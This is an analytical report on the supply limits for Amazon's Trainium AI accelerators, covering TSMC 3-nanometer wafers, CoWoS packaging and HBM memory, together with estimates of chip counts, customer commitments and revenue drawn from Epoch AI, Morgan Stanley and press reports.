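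Amazon's share is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips shipped in 2025. At 59 assemblies per wafer, they needed roughly 37,000 CoWoS wafers, or about 6 percent of the 580,000 to 625,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates were available for chips that year. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.7 million Trainium3 chips for 2026 implies about 58,000 wafers, or 5 percent of a total of 1.2 million. Amazon would make many more chips without increasing its share, because TSMC's total would grow at least as fast.

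Some lists of CoWoS customers name the company that places the order, and others name the company that uses the chips. Wafers for Trainium2 might appear under Marvell, and those for Trainium3 under Alchip or Amazon. Epoch AI counts both under Amazon. Adding an Alchip figure from one list to an Amazon figure from another would count some wafers twice.

TSMC also changes its allocations during the year. DIGITIMES's *台積3/2奈米、CoWoS仍吃緊 AWS、聯發科、TPU產能配置有變* (2026) reported in September that TSMC had adjusted the capacity it had allocated to AWS, MediaTek and Google's TPUs as large customers changed their orders.

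### Alchip's 60,000 wafers

In March 2026 AI Gossip (2026), an account on an investors' forum, wrote that Alchip had reserved 60,000 CoWoS wafers a month at TSMC, but that figure for Trainium is almost certainly wrong as printed. The post credits Dan Nystedt, a commentator on Taiwanese technology companies, and cites unnamed media for the number. It adds that Trainium3 could provide 75 percent of Alchip's revenue in 2026.

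At that monthly rate, Alchip would receive 720,000 wafers a year, nearly as many as Nvidia. If TSMC makes about 1.2 million and Nvidia has booked at least 800,000, at most about 400,000 remain for everyone else. Alchip's 720,000 wafers would also be enough for 21 million Trainium3 chips, about twelve times Morgan Stanley's forecast.

A yearly figure makes much more sense. It would cover about 1.8 million chips, close to the 1.7 million that Morgan Stanley expects for 2026. Analysts also tend to count by year. For example, a July 2025 Morgan Stanley note, summarized on LunarCrush, forecast Alchip's CoWoS wafers for the whole of 2026. Someone most likely changed "per year" to "per month" while repeating the story.

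The yearly figure of 60,000 wafers still seems too high for Alchip alone. Morgan Stanley expects Alchip to help produce only 330,000 Trainium3 chips in 2026, which would need about 11,000 wafers. The figure may therefore cover the entire Trainium3 program, including the chips for which Annapurna buys the components itself. Some of the wafers could also be for other customers, since the post mentions that Alchip was working on CoWoS allocation for Microsoft's Maia chips. Either way, the figure is a poor basis for forecasting Alchip's sales.

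### Other packagers

Specialist packaging companies offer methods similar to CoWoS. The largest are ASE, a Taiwanese group that owns SPIL, and Amkor, an American company. In August 2024 DIGITIMES forecast that the two would together reach 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, about a quarter of TSMC's level. AI Gossip (2025) relayed a later report that ASE, Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC had raised capacity from 26,000 to 40,000. Powertech, another Taiwanese packager, has won large orders from American AI chip companies, according to TrendForce, and planned to double its investment in 2026.

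There is little evidence that any of them packages Trainium. In a February 2026 press release, *Cloud giants’ shift to ASICs for cost/performance efficiency makes production excellence*, Alchip says it plans capacity with outside packagers as well as TSMC, but it is describing its business in general. Patel and colleagues mention that Marvell has package design work at other vendors but do not link it to a particular chip.

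An outside company could most easily take over the last step, mounting finished assemblies on the substrate. TSMC has long sent some of that work to packagers such as ASE, so one of them may already be doing it for Trainium without this having been reported. Moving the whole process would be harder. ASE and Amkor both have methods that use organic wiring layers, so Trainium would be easier to move than a chip whose wiring layer is a large piece of silicon. Amazon would still have to redesign the wiring layer to fit the new factory's design rules and repeat months of reliability tests with expensive memory attached.

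Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a separate wiring layer. The newer EMIB-T version already supports packages larger than six reticles, and Intel plans to support packages larger than twelve by 2028. Google has reportedly chosen EMIB over CoWoS-L for a future TPU (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*). That is a serious endorsement, though Chang has reported yield problems with the method.

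Amazon has shown no sign of following Google. The DIGITIMES report from December says that AWS is staying with TSMC and its other Taiwanese suppliers despite the shortage, rather than turning to Samsung or Intel. Trainium's assemblies are so small that Amazon would gain little from EMIB-T's support for very large packages. Amazon could still benefit if Google moves, because TSMC would have more CoWoS capacity for its remaining customers.

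More packaging capacity won't help if substrates run short. Jun He named ABF substrates, along with memory, as a coming bottleneck and expected supply to be tight for several years. Chip companies are responding by buying from more suppliers, but materials from different suppliers bend and expand differently, which makes packaging harder to control. His comments were about the whole industry, but Trainium is exposed because its substrate has so many layers. If each of twenty layers came out right 99 percent of the time (an illustrative figure), only about 82 percent of the substrates would be usable. Manufacturers can at least find defective substrates before mounting dies or memory on them.

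## Memory: where the HBM comes from

Amazon depends on TSMC alone for Trainium's wafers, but it can buy HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Its choice among them has already affected how fast the chips run. Having three suppliers gives Amazon limited protection against shortages in late 2026, because SK Hynix reports that its customers want more than twice the HBM it can make.

### How a stack is built

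HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The manufacturer prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches thousands of holes through each die and fills them with copper so signals can travel vertically. It then grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimeter and stacks the dies, usually eight or twelve at a time, on a base die. The finished stack is less than a millimeter tall, and the base die passes data between it and the accelerator.

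SK Hynix bonds the layers differently from Samsung and Micron. It melts the solder in all the layers at once and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron have pressed the dies together one at a time, with heat, onto an insulating film. Dies this thin warp easily, and one bad joint can spoil the stack. If each die bonds correctly 99 percent of the time (an invented figure), 92 percent of eight-die stacks work, but only 89 percent of twelve-die stacks do.

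The same three firms also make most of the world's DRAM, and a newcomer would have to master DRAM production before it could start stacking the chips. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, is trying to do both while export rules limit the tools it can buy. Accelerator designers also test a supplier's stacks for months before accepting them, so even switching among the three suppliers takes planning.

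HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for factory capacity. Micron has estimated that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary server memory. A memory maker therefore needs roughly three times the price per bit to earn the same revenue from a wafer. When phone and server makers bid up the price of ordinary DRAM, Amazon has to pay more for HBM or risk losing wafers to ordinary DRAM.

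### From Trainium2 to Trainium3

The number of data lines, or pins, and the speed of each one determine how fast a chip can read its memory:

bandwidth = pins per stack × speed per pin ÷ 8 × number of stacks

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. The supplier names and pin speeds in the table come from Patel and colleagues, and Amazon has not confirmed them.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
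| HBM3E supplier | Samsung | SK Hynix and Micron |
| Stacks | 4 | 4 |
| Memory dies per stack | 8 | 12 |
| Capacity | 4 × 24 GB = 96 GB | 4 × 36 GB = 144 GB |
| Pins per stack | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Speed per pin | 5.7 Gb/s | 9.6 Gb/s |
| Bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |

The ratio between the two results matches the 1.7-fold gain given in Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS’ new AI chip, Trainium3*. Tom's Hardware lists eight stacks for each chip instead of four, but this is probably an error. With eight stacks, each stack in Trainium3 would hold only 18 gigabytes, or six dies, and its pins would run at 4.8 gigabits per second, about half the speed HBM3E is built for.

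Faster memory mattered more because Amazon was also adding capacity. A chip generating text has to read much of its memory at every step. Trainium3 can read all 144 gigabytes of its memory in about 29 milliseconds, while Trainium2 needs 33 milliseconds to read its smaller memory. At Trainium2's pin speed, reading 144 gigabytes would take 49 milliseconds, so a model that filled Trainium3's memory would have run more slowly than one that filled Trainium2's.

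Samsung may be only partly responsible for Trainium2's slow memory. Faster stacks alone might not have fixed it, because the memory interface on the compute die also has to support their speed, and Amazon redesigned that die for Trainium3.

A million Trainium3 chips need four million HBM stacks, which contain 48 million memory dies. If each die covers 110 square millimeters, about 579 fit on a wafer, so the memory would take at least 83,000 DRAM wafers, even if every die works. The compute dies for the same chips would take fewer wafers, roughly 45,000 to 71,000 from TSMC, assuming 800-square-millimeter dies and the higher of the two defect rates used earlier.

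### How Amazon buys it

Memory makers usually agree on HBM volumes and prices with large customers a year ahead. On October 28, 2026, SK Hynix's finance chief said it had settled 2027 terms with its main customers (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). TSMC cannot start packaging without the HBM stacks, so Epoch AI assumes they arrive at least eight weeks before the accelerators ship.

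In addition to the yearly talks, SK Hynix now has longer contracts with 14 customers, including large cloud companies, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The contracts usually run for five years, and prices can move only within an agreed range. Customers also pay deposits, which make it costly to back out. SK Hynix hardly needs the cash, because it had net cash of 98.7 trillion won, about $74 billion, at the end of September, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*.

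SK Hynix has not named the 14, but Amazon may well be one of them. If it is, its contract might cover mostly ordinary memory, which Amazon buys in huge quantities for its other servers. No public agreement commits any of the three suppliers to deliver HBM for Trainium.

It is also unclear who buys the memory for the Trainium3 chips that Alchip supplies. Patel and colleagues report that Alchip gets components for the Anita version directly from TSMC, but TSMC does not make HBM. Amazon could buy the stacks itself and have them delivered to TSMC for packaging, a common arrangement for custom chips. It probably does, because buying them would strain Alchip's finances. The 330,000 chips that Morgan Stanley expects Alchip to help produce in 2026 need 1.32 million stacks. At an assumed $550 each, those would cost $726 million, nearly three-quarters of Alchip's 2025 revenue.

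If Amazon does buy all the memory, it can move stacks between the Anita and Mariana versions when one is delayed. But it also risks paying for memory it cannot use, for example if TSMC delivers compute dies late.

### The shortage in late 2026

SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won, about $79 billion, and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won. Revenue was more than four times as high as a year earlier (Hsiao, 2026). The operating margin was 80 percent, so the company spent about $20 to earn each $100 of sales. Margins that high normally lead manufacturers to build factories until prices fall, which has happened repeatedly in the memory business.

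*SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects this shortage to last through 2030. Its management argues that new plants take years to build and that each one adds less memory than it used to, because HBM is harder to make and finer manufacturing processes no longer add as many bits per wafer. The company has an interest in that forecast, since customers who expect a long shortage sign longer contracts.

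SK Hynix is expanding cautiously. Its M15X plant should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, mainly adding HBM4, and the company plans to spend much more on new capacity in 2027. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company will open the clean rooms of its new plants in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. This protects SK Hynix from a glut but makes a sudden increase in supply unlikely.

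The company also describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but signed long-term contracts cover only somewhat more than half of total capacity in 2027 and 2028. The rest of the claim relies on purchases still under discussion. The company says it will keep the remaining capacity flexible (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*), so a late buyer with enough money could still get some of it.

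The claim that demand is twice supply may be inflated too. In a shortage, buyers often ask several suppliers for the same memory and expect to receive only part of it. Deposits discourage this once a contract is signed, but not during negotiations. Still, the shortage is real, because customers are changing their products to use less memory even though this reduces performance.

Memory makers don't publish prices per stack, and SK Hynix's results show only which way HBM prices are moving. Its finance chief said the 2027 terms reflect HBM4's higher value and will noticeably narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM. Since higher HBM prices narrow the gap, HBM must currently be less profitable. SK Hynix's quarterly revenue from all products was also more than twice the $35 billion that Micron estimated for the entire HBM market in 2025. Ordinary memory has evidently become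 very lucrative, so Amazon has to outbid server and phone makers as well as Nvidia.

Amazon can afford higher HBM prices. At $550 a stack, memory would cost $2,200 per Trainium3, about a tenth of the $20,000 to $25,000 that SemiAnalysis estimates for the whole chip. If the memory price doubled, the chip would cost about 10 percent more. That would hurt Amazon much less than a memory shortage that kept it from building the chip.

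Nvidia is Amazon's strongest rival for HBM. In July 2026 it announced a partnership with SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, that includes a long-term supply of HBM4 for its Vera Rubin systems (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal*). The $500 billion also covers a large data center in South Korea, so it is a poor guide to how much memory Nvidia will get. Chen (2026), in *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM*, describes the documents as letters of intent, which are usually weaker than purchase contracts. But SK Hynix is unlikely to put Trainium ahead of a customer that large.

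### HBM4 for Trainium4

Trainium4 will use HBM4 and its faster successor, HBM4E. Annapurna's cofounder Nafea Bshara confirmed this to the Korea Economic Daily in December 2026, according to *Amazon in Talks With Samsung and SK Hynix for Next-Gen Memory* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper also reported that Amazon was negotiating with Samsung and SK Hynix and had not yet signed with either. *Even Amazon is in line to buy Samsung's HBM4 chips* (Shaik, 2026) gives the same account, but both articles appear to rely on the one Korean report.

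Amazon is negotiating rather late. SK Hynix settled its 2027 volumes with its main customers five weeks earlier, and chips shipping in July 2027 would need their memory by early May. However, Amazon may already have a general allocation from SK Hynix that it can use for Trainium4. It also has more time if Morgan Stanley is right that no Trainium4 chips will arrive before 2028.

Amazon's decision to raise its bandwidth target from four times Trainium3's to five, which 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) also reports, limits which memory it can use. With 2,048 pins on each of eight stacks, the required speeds are:

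- four times the bandwidth: 19.7 TB/s, or 9.6 Gb/s per pin
- five times the bandwidth: 24.6 TB/s, or 12 Gb/s per pin

The original HBM4 standard specifies 8 gigabits per second. Suppliers sell faster parts, but fewer of their stacks will pass a test at 12 gigabits per second. This may be why Bshara also mentioned HBM4E. Amazon raised its target at an awkward time, because Nvidia has reportedly lowered its HBM4 bandwidth requirements to ease its supply problems.

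The evidence of volume production is clearest for SK Hynix. It is shipping twelve-die HBM4 to major customers and expects HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the last quarter of 2026. It says its HBM4 yields are above plan, and it has delivered samples of HBM4E.

Samsung has probably recovered from the HBM3E problems that Patel and colleagues describe. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung had more HBM revenue than SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026. That makes Trainium2 a poor guide to what Samsung can supply now, although total revenue doesn't prove that Samsung's HBM4 can run at the speed Amazon wants.

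Micron supplies memory for Trainium3 but is not named in the reports about Trainium4. It may join later, or it may already have an unreported agreement with Amazon. If neither is true, Amazon would have only two sources for its most advanced memory. Neither Micron nor the other two companies have announced that their HBM4 has passed Amazon's tests.

Each Trainium4 would use eight HBM stacks, twice as many as a Trainium3, so a million chips would need eight million stacks and about 96 million memory dies. Its memory would also depend on TSMC in a new way, because TSMC makes the base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4, although Samsung makes its own. A disruption in Taiwan could therefore stop production of some of Trainium4's memory as well as its compute dies.

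Amazon expects Trainium4 to have ten times Trainium3's computing performance with twice the memory. If it does, a data center could provide the same computing performance with a fifth as many HBM stacks, or two-fifths as many for work limited by memory bandwidth. Amazon will still buy more memory because it will want far more computing in total, but if a shortage cut its supply of stacks by 10 percent, Amazon would lose more computing than before.

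Amazon could build more chips from the same amount of memory by using shorter stacks. SK Hynix confirmed that some customers are moving from twelve dies per stack to eight for this reason, and it has planned for a shift from twelve-die HBM4 to eight-die HBM4E. The table assumes 24-gigabit dies for HBM4 and 32-gigabit dies for HBM4E.

| Memory for Trainium4 | Memory dies per chip | Capacity per chip |
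|---|---|---|
| Eight 12-die stacks of HBM4 | 96 | 288 GB |
| Eight 8-die stacks of HBM4 | 64 | 192 GB |
| Eight 8-die stacks of HBM4E | 64 | 256 GB |

Eight-die HBM4E would cut the number of dies by a third but capacity by only 11 percent, and Amazon would fall slightly short of its capacity target. It would still need the same number of stacks, so the change would help with a shortage of memory dies but not of base dies or packaging.

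### Trainium3SR

Amazon's newest product, Trainium3SR, uses much less HBM for part of its work. The chip that generates the answer keeps its data in SRAM on the die, so it doesn't have to wait for HBM.

Dotson reports that Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, produces 400 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with Trainium3SR. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Xie and colleagues. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the system reads 27.5 gigabytes per token. Generating 2,200 tokens a second for a single answer would therefore require about 60 terabytes a second, the full memory bandwidth of twelve Trainium3 chips. The real figure may be lower, because software can sometimes produce several tokens from one pass through the parameters.

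However, SRAM takes up far more silicon than DRAM to store the same data. All of Ergo's parameters would occupy 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Four Trainium3 chips can hold that in 16 HBM stacks, whose memory dies take up about a third of a DRAM wafer. Assuming an SRAM chip held 1 gigabyte, Amazon would need 550 of them, or about 12 logic wafers at 45 usable dies per wafer.

A system that kept the whole model in SRAM would thus save a little memory but use many logic wafers, which Amazon also finds hard to get. It would still need HBM, because Trainium3 needs its own copy of the parameters to process the prompt. Amazon could use fewer wafers by keeping only part of the model in SRAM and the rest in HBM.

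The comparison is closer for customers who pay for speed. An HBM-based chip can serve only a few users at once when each wants very fast answers, so Amazon would need many more Trainium3 chips, each with four HBM stacks, to offer that service without SRAM. Whether Trainium3SR saves HBM overall therefore depends on how many answers its SRAM chips can produce at once.

Amazon might also avoid the tightest wafer supply. SRAM cells barely shrank between TSMC's 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes, so an SRAM chip made on the older process would lose little memory capacity. The chip might not need CoWoS either, since it has no HBM to connect. Amazon has not said which process the chip uses. The 5-nanometer process also has limited spare production capacity, because TSMC is converting some of its equipment to 3-nanometer work.

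The effect on Amazon's memory purchases is probably small for now, because the fast version of Ergo is in limited preview. EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System With Ergo Output Up to 2,200 Tokens* (2026) reports that Amazon has not announced a price for it. If the price is high, most customers will stay on the slower service, which runs entirely on chips with HBM.

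## How many chips Amazon can get

To finish one Trainium3, Amazon needs two working compute dies, room on a CoWoS wafer for two assemblies, and four HBM stacks. A surplus of one part can't make up for a shortage of another, so output over any period is the smallest of three numbers:

chips = y × min(good dies ÷ 2, CoWoS places ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 4)

A CoWoS place is the space for one assembly on a CoWoS wafer, and y is the share of assemblies that work. Each failed assembly wastes a die, a place and two stacks, so a lower y reduces all three numbers in the same proportion. The formula leaves out the small losses from mounting assemblies on their substrates.

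### A worked example

For one month of production, assume:

- 8,000 3-nanometer wafers, with 45 good dies on each
- 6,500 CoWoS wafers, with 59 places on each
- 740,000 HBM stacks
- 98 percent of assemblies work

The figure of 45 dies per wafer is the yield for an 800-square-millimeter die with spare circuits, at the higher of the two defect rates used earlier. The wafer and stack quantities are invented, but they are close to what Amazon would need to reach Morgan Stanley's forecast of 2 million Trainium3 chips in 2027. In this case the dies limit output to 176,000 chips a month, or about 2.1 million a year, and Amazon has 20,000 HBM stacks left over.

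| Change from the starting case | Dies allow | CoWoS allows | Memory allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176,000 | 188,000 | 181,000 | Dies |
| 10% more 3-nanometer wafers | 194,000 | 188,000 | 181,000 | Memory |
| 10% fewer CoWoS wafers | 176,000 | 169,000 | 181,000 | CoWoS |
| 10% fewer HBM stacks | 176,000 | 188,000 | 163,000 | Memory |
| Half the defect rate | 216,000 | 188,000 | 181,000 | Memory |
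| No spare circuits on the die | 114,000 | 188,000 | 181,000 | Dies |
| Only 95% of assemblies work | 171,000 | 182,000 | 176,000 | Dies |

Ten percent more wafers would raise output by less than 3 percent, because Amazon could use only about 220 extra wafers before memory ran out. It has to expand all three supplies together, so an announcement that it has secured more of one is weak evidence of how many chips it will get. The output estimate depends most on the assumption about spare circuits, and falls by more than a third without them.

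The three supplies are also needed at different times. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. For a Trainium3 to ship by the end of 2027, its dies would have to be ready by about September 10 and its memory by early November. Amazon can store surplus dies and stacks, so a one-month shortage of one part does less harm than a year-long shortage.

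### Epoch AI's study of 2025

Epoch AI compared the parts that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025 with the total supply of those parts. It used mostly financial filings and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips of each type the companies shipped. It then multiplied each count by the wafer area, packaging and memory that one chip needs, with an allowance for failures. For Nvidia and AMD, it also added parts held in inventory.

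They had to estimate total supply separately for each part. For wafers, they divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometer families by an assumed price per wafer, then scaled the result up to include other foundries. For packaging, they drew a straight line between published estimates of TSMC's year-end capacity. They measured HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimates of the whole market. They then shifted each supply figure back by the time lag, so that it covered the months when 2025's chips used the parts.

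| Part | Months counted | Supply in those months | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | September 2024 to August 2025 | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | November 2024 to November 2025 | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| HBM | November 2024 to November 2025 | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI used Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results gives the margin of error. This method can't show whether the ranges themselves are wrong. It also treats the inputs as independent, although a mistake in the number of chips would raise or lower all three shares together. Even so, no plausible mistake would close the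 gap between 12 and 90 percent.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components data describes a fuller version of the study, which puts the shares at about 87 percent of CoWoS, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of logic wafers. It uses a 10-week lag for logic because it counts from when the wafer is finished, while Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12 weeks. The results change little, which suggests that the exact lag is not important over a whole year, though it matters more for single quarters.

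The shares alone don't quite establish Epoch AI's conclusion that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in 2025. Few companies besides accelerator designers buy HBM, so the largest designers would use most of it even in a glut. The shares are better evidence of how fast those designers could have grown. They used 12 percent of logic wafers, so they could in principle have doubled their use by outbidding phone and computer companies for another 12 percent. But they already used 90 percent of HBM, so they had almost no one left to outbid and had to wait for new factories.

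The quarterly figures give some support to the view that memory is the constraint. The four designers' share of HBM was between 64 and 68 percent through 2024 and reached 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Their share of CoWoS fell during 2025 as TSMC expanded capacity.

### Amazon's own share

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had 6 percent of the 2025 HBM market. Subtracting the other three companies' shares from the total leaves Amazon with about 7 percent of CoWoS. Its share of advanced logic wafers was probably near 1 percent, if each 5-nanometer wafer produced about 27 Trainium2 chips. A buyer this small can grow quickly when a supplier favors it, but it has little influence over how much its suppliers build.

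These shares are probably too low, because Epoch AI did not count inventories of finished chips and memory. Alchip or Marvell may hold finished chips before Amazon takes delivery, and Amazon may buy memory long before TSMC packages it. Based on Epoch AI's shipment figures and lags, Amazon bought parts for about 1.2 million chips in 2025. If it had also stockpiled another quarter's worth of memory, enough for about 390,000 chips, its share of HBM would rise from 6 to 8 percent. TrendForce also estimates 8 percent, although its figure may differ from Epoch AI's for other reasons.

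### Wafers since 2025

Amazon's main chip in 2025 was the 5-nanometer Trainium2. Trainium3 needs 3-nanometer wafers, as do the newest accelerators from Nvidia, Google and AMD. The 12 percent figure combines the two process families, so it doesn't show how much competition there was about to be for 3-nanometer wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 280,000 advanced wafers in 2025, nearly all from the 5-nanometer family. The same number of 3-nanometer wafers would have been about a fifth of the world's 3-nanometer output that year.

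Amazon's needs are smaller but no longer trivial. TSMC shipped about 133,000 3-nanometer wafers a month in the last quarter of 2025, and making two million Trainium3 chips a year would take 6 to 9 percent of that output. Outbidding other customers is also harder than one would expect from the low overall share, because Apple, one of TSMC's most valuable customers, probably used more 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together.

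Recent statements also suggest that 3-nanometer supply limits Amazon more than packaging does. Amazon's Peter DeSantis did not specify which kind of TSMC supply worried him in November, but Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026), a summary of the same Bloomberg report, describes the limit as 3-nanometer supply. That is one small outlet's reading, but it fits with TSMC's claim in August that it had nearly caught up with demand for packaging.

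Wafers are therefore probably the tightest of the three limits on Trainium3 now, and packaging the loosest. Memory is close behind wafers, since SK Hynix reports demand at more than twice its supply. Wafers rank first mainly because Amazon has three possible sources of HBM3E memory but only one of 3-nanometer wafers. Memory could easily become the tighter limit with Trainium4, which needs twice as many memory stacks per chip.

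### Counting the chips

Amazon's best disclosure covers Trainium2. On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million of the chips had "landed," and on that day's earnings call it said over 1.4 million. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure may describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data suggests that these ambiguities add an error of perhaps 10 percent.

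Before this disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated about 2.5 million. Its *Changelog* records the cut to 1.4 million in March 2026. The old estimate started from Project Rainier, the group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that two of its sites held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then had to guess what fraction of all Trainium2 chips this was. A version of the calculation that it later published gave a central estimate of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

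If the two sites really held about 1.03 million chips, they had 74 percent of all Trainium2 chips, going by Amazon's total. Epoch AI's assumptions implied a little under 60 percent. So either Anthropic had a larger share of the chips than Epoch AI guessed, or the sites held fewer chips than they appeared to. Epoch AI is careful and had satellite data, yet its count was nearly 80 percent too high, which is a reason to be cautious about other outside counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports less confidence in its Trainium figures than in those for any other designer.

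Counts of the older chips differ even more. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, which would leave about a million older chips after subtracting Trainium2. A SemiAnalysis chart implies only about 200,000. The low figure looks more likely, because TrendForce's *AWS’s Trainium3 Reportedly Draws Interest from Large, Mid-Sized Clients, Ramping Early ’26* (2025) projected that Amazon's shipments of its own AI chips would more than double in 2025, though TrendForce may have counted differently. Adding about 300,000 Trainium2 chips to the low figure gives 500,000 for 2024, and about 1.1 million in 2025 would be more than double that. On Omdia's figure, shipments would have fallen.

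| Generation | Number of chips | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 and Inferentia | 200,000 to 1 million | Deliveries in 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Trainium2 | About 300,000 | Deliveries in 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Trainium2 | About 1.1 million | Deliveries in 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Trainium2 | Over 1.4 million | Total "landed" by early February 2026 | Amazon |
| Trainium3 | 180,000 | Production in 2025, forecast in February 2025 | Morgan Stanley |
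| Trainium3 | 1.7 million | Production in 2026, forecast | Morgan Stanley |
| Trainium3 | 2 million | Production in 2027, forecast | Morgan Stanley |

The uncertainty about the oldest chips has little effect on total computing power, because each has only about 30 percent of Trainium2's rated performance. Even a million of them would equal about 300,000 Trainium2 chips. The gap in public figures for Trainium3 matters far more. Epoch AI had no estimate of the number of Trainium3 chips as of February 2026, so the count depends almost entirely on one bank's forecasts.

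In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, including those Amazon buys from Nvidia. AWS plans to deploy two million Nvidia chips over the next two years. If it was already installing them at that rate, one million a year, about 1.25 million a year would be left for Trainium, well below Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.7 million for 2026.

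Both figures can still be right, because Amazon may have been installing fewer Nvidia chips in 2026 than it plans for the next two years, and chips made late in the year won't run until the following year. But 2.25 million is close to the upper limit for Trainium installations at that time. For Amazon to install three million or more Trainium chips in 2026, installations would have to rise very steeply in the last months of the year.

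### Orders and revenue

Customers have reserved chips faster than Amazon can get them. Jassy described Trainium2 as fully subscribed in October 2025. Two quarters later, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Trainium3 was also nearly fully subscribed, and customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium. In October 2026 Jassy said commitments for Trainium and Graviton together had grown more than twentyfold in a year, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), which also reports a backlog of $578 billion in signed contracts for all AWS services.

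Amazon doesn't say how many chips its customers' $225 billion in commitments would cover, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In February 2026 Amazon said Trainium and Graviton together were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $10 billion. If all of that had come from the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, each would have earned about $7,100 a year. If a Trainium3 earns one to two times that much and customers rent it for five years, the commitments would cover 3.2 to 6.3 million chips. Morgan Stanley expects Amazon to make 3.7 million Trainium3 chips in 2026 and 2027 combined, so existing customers may already have a claim on most or all of them.

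Contract lengths could change this estimate a lot. Ten-year contracts would need half as many chips at any one time, and some customers will receive Trainium4 instead. The estimate also shows that "fully subscribed" is weaker evidence of huge demand than it sounds, because one very large customer can reserve a whole generation if the supply is small enough.

Anthropic has been that customer. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel et al., September 2025) counted more than 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for Anthropic at three Amazon campuses, the largest of which would hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. It also found that Anthropic's needs exceeded Amazon's own and that Anthropic was heavily involved in Trainium's design. Belcourt, an automated stock-research site, mentions a later Anthropic deal worth more than $100 billion, which was not yet included in AWS's $364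 billion backlog in early 2026. Belcourt is a weak source, but the backlog grew by $214 billion by the end of September, which is enough to include a deal of that size.

OpenAI is a newer Trainium customer. TechSpot reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed billions of dollars to the chips, and Amazon (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies that signed new AWS agreements in the third quarter. Not all spending under the AWS agreements will go to Trainium, since AWS also rents out Nvidia chips and ordinary servers. Smaller customers may have to wait behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and from late 2027 any chips Amazon sells for use outside AWS will come out of the same supply.

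Jassy has also described AWS capacity in general as scarce. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports him saying that it was booked for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. StatementDog's summary of the July call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, says that most capacity for both 2027 and 2028 is already taken. The two sources may describe different kinds of capacity, or the Chinese summary may be imprecise.

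Amazon's revenue from its own chips has grown quickly, but the published figures are harder to compare than they look.

| Results for | Yearly revenue rate | What Amazon included |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over $20 billion | The "chips business" |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over $25 billion | Custom silicon |

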